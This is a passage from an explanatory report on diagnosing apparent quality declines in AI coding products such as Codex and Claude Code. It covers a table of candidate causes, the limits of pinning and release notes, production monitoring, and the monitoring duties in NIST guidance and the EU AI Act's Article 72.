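The investigation also missed a fault in the Codex software. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), the fault shipped on 1 October 2025, and nobody identified it until johnzfitch reported it on 8 January 2026. It can't explain the complaints from September, which came before it shipped. OpenAI had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, where the fault first appeared, but such tests can reveal a fault only if their tasks trigger it.

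### What each cause should look like

The table gives the result to expect if only one cause is at work. "Old requests" means stored requests sent through the current product.

| Cause | Bare-model probes | Full-product probes | Old requests | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date cue | Steady if they contain no date | Change | Change, unless they keep their old date | Swapping the date reproduces the change |
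| Server load | Change at busy times | Change at busy times | Change at busy times | The change follows response time, not the date |
| User mix | Steady | Steady | Steady | New requests give the new rate even on the old model |
| Retraining | Change | Change | Change | The old snapshot brings back the old rate |
| System prompt | Steady | Change | Change | The old prompt brings back the old rate |
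| Harness fault | Steady | Change if they trigger the fault | Change if they trigger the fault | The change appears only in certain versions or kinds of session |
| Changed expectations | Steady | Steady | Steady | Complaints rise but blind ratings don't |

The retraining row assumes that the bare-model probes use the same snapshot as the product. When several causes coincide, their rows combine. For example, an operator who moved to Opus 4.7 on 16 April would have seen results change on the bare-model probes because of the new weights, and on the full-product probes because of both the weights and the prompt.

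Users' expectations can change because the novelty wears off, they attempt harder work, or they read other people's complaints. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that the tooling or infrastructure around a model often turns out to be the cause of an apparent decline, so complaints deserve an investigation even when the weights haven't changed.

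The number of complaints is a poor measure of quality because it also depends on how easy it is to complain. After OpenAI improved the Codex feedback command, its engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. To test whether users' expectations have changed, an operator can mix stored replies from before and after the complaints, match them by type of request, hide the dates and ask people to rate them. If the ratings are equal but complaints have risen, changed expectations are a plausible cause.

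### Preventing and disclosing changes

Requesting a snapshot by its dated name, known as pinning, protects a customer when the provider points an alias at a different model. Pinning would not have helped with Claude Code, because the weights stayed the same. Customers also need to keep the product version, the prompt and the effort setting constant, as far as the product allows. But anyone who had frozen a Claude Code version from late March would have kept the caching bug after Anthropic fixed it.

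Release notes help date a change but rarely give its size. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list dated changes to the product, such as account switching on 30 October. For the February update to GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI described a more measured tone and clearer answers, and Sam Altman called it "Not a huge change". Customers have to measure the effect of such a change on their own product.

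Status pages appear sooner but often contain even less detail. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), dated 27 October, listed three affected API services but no cause. An operator can at least record the time of the notice and compare it with the monitor's data.

Changes to system prompts are harder to follow. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) quotes a user who found it deceptive to change the prompt after publishing benchmark results with an older one. It also mentions a user who reported that the word limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and who got better results by adding instructions to counteract them. InfoQ treats the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but telling a model to check its work might help under any prompt. Storing the exact prompt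 with each request, where the customer can see it, would show whether the text had changed.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it also plans a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which a new version runs for a while before everyone gets it. A soak that runs only from Monday to Thursday would miss weekend users, and one made up of short, fresh sessions would not have triggered the caching bug.

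Continuous production tests send tasks through the same product that customers use. Anthropic says that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and Tibo describes a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use. Scheduled tests should include awkward cases, such as a session that resumes after an hour or a conversation that Codex has summarised three times. These tests matter most for automated work. InfoQ quotes a user who points out that a person notices bad output immediately, but in a pipeline it may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

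### Official guidance and legal duties

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described the problems of monitoring but has not set requirements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The caching bug fell into at least two of these, because it lowered the quality of the code and caused repeated cache misses. A company that gives each category to a separate team could easily miss that the two symptoms had the same cause.

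The main obstacles Rao and colleagues list include detecting drift, a shortage of reliable reference answers, and logs scattered across many machines. They also found a need for agreed baselines and for thresholds that trigger a review. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" How often to monitor remains an open question.

The European Union does require providers to monitor deployed AI systems, but only those that its AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the provider to set up and document monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover the system's interactions with other AI systems.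 The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, but the duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities.

The provider must base all this on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. Companies that already monitor their products under certain other EU laws can add the AI requirements to their existing plans, as long as the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions can do the same for some high-risk systems.

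The provider here is whoever puts the high-risk system on the market, which may be a company that rents its language model from somebody else. That company has to monitor the system throughout the system's lifetime, even though it may not learn when the underlying model or servers change. Article 72 doesn't specify how often to test, which measures to use or how large a change should prompt an investigation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template.
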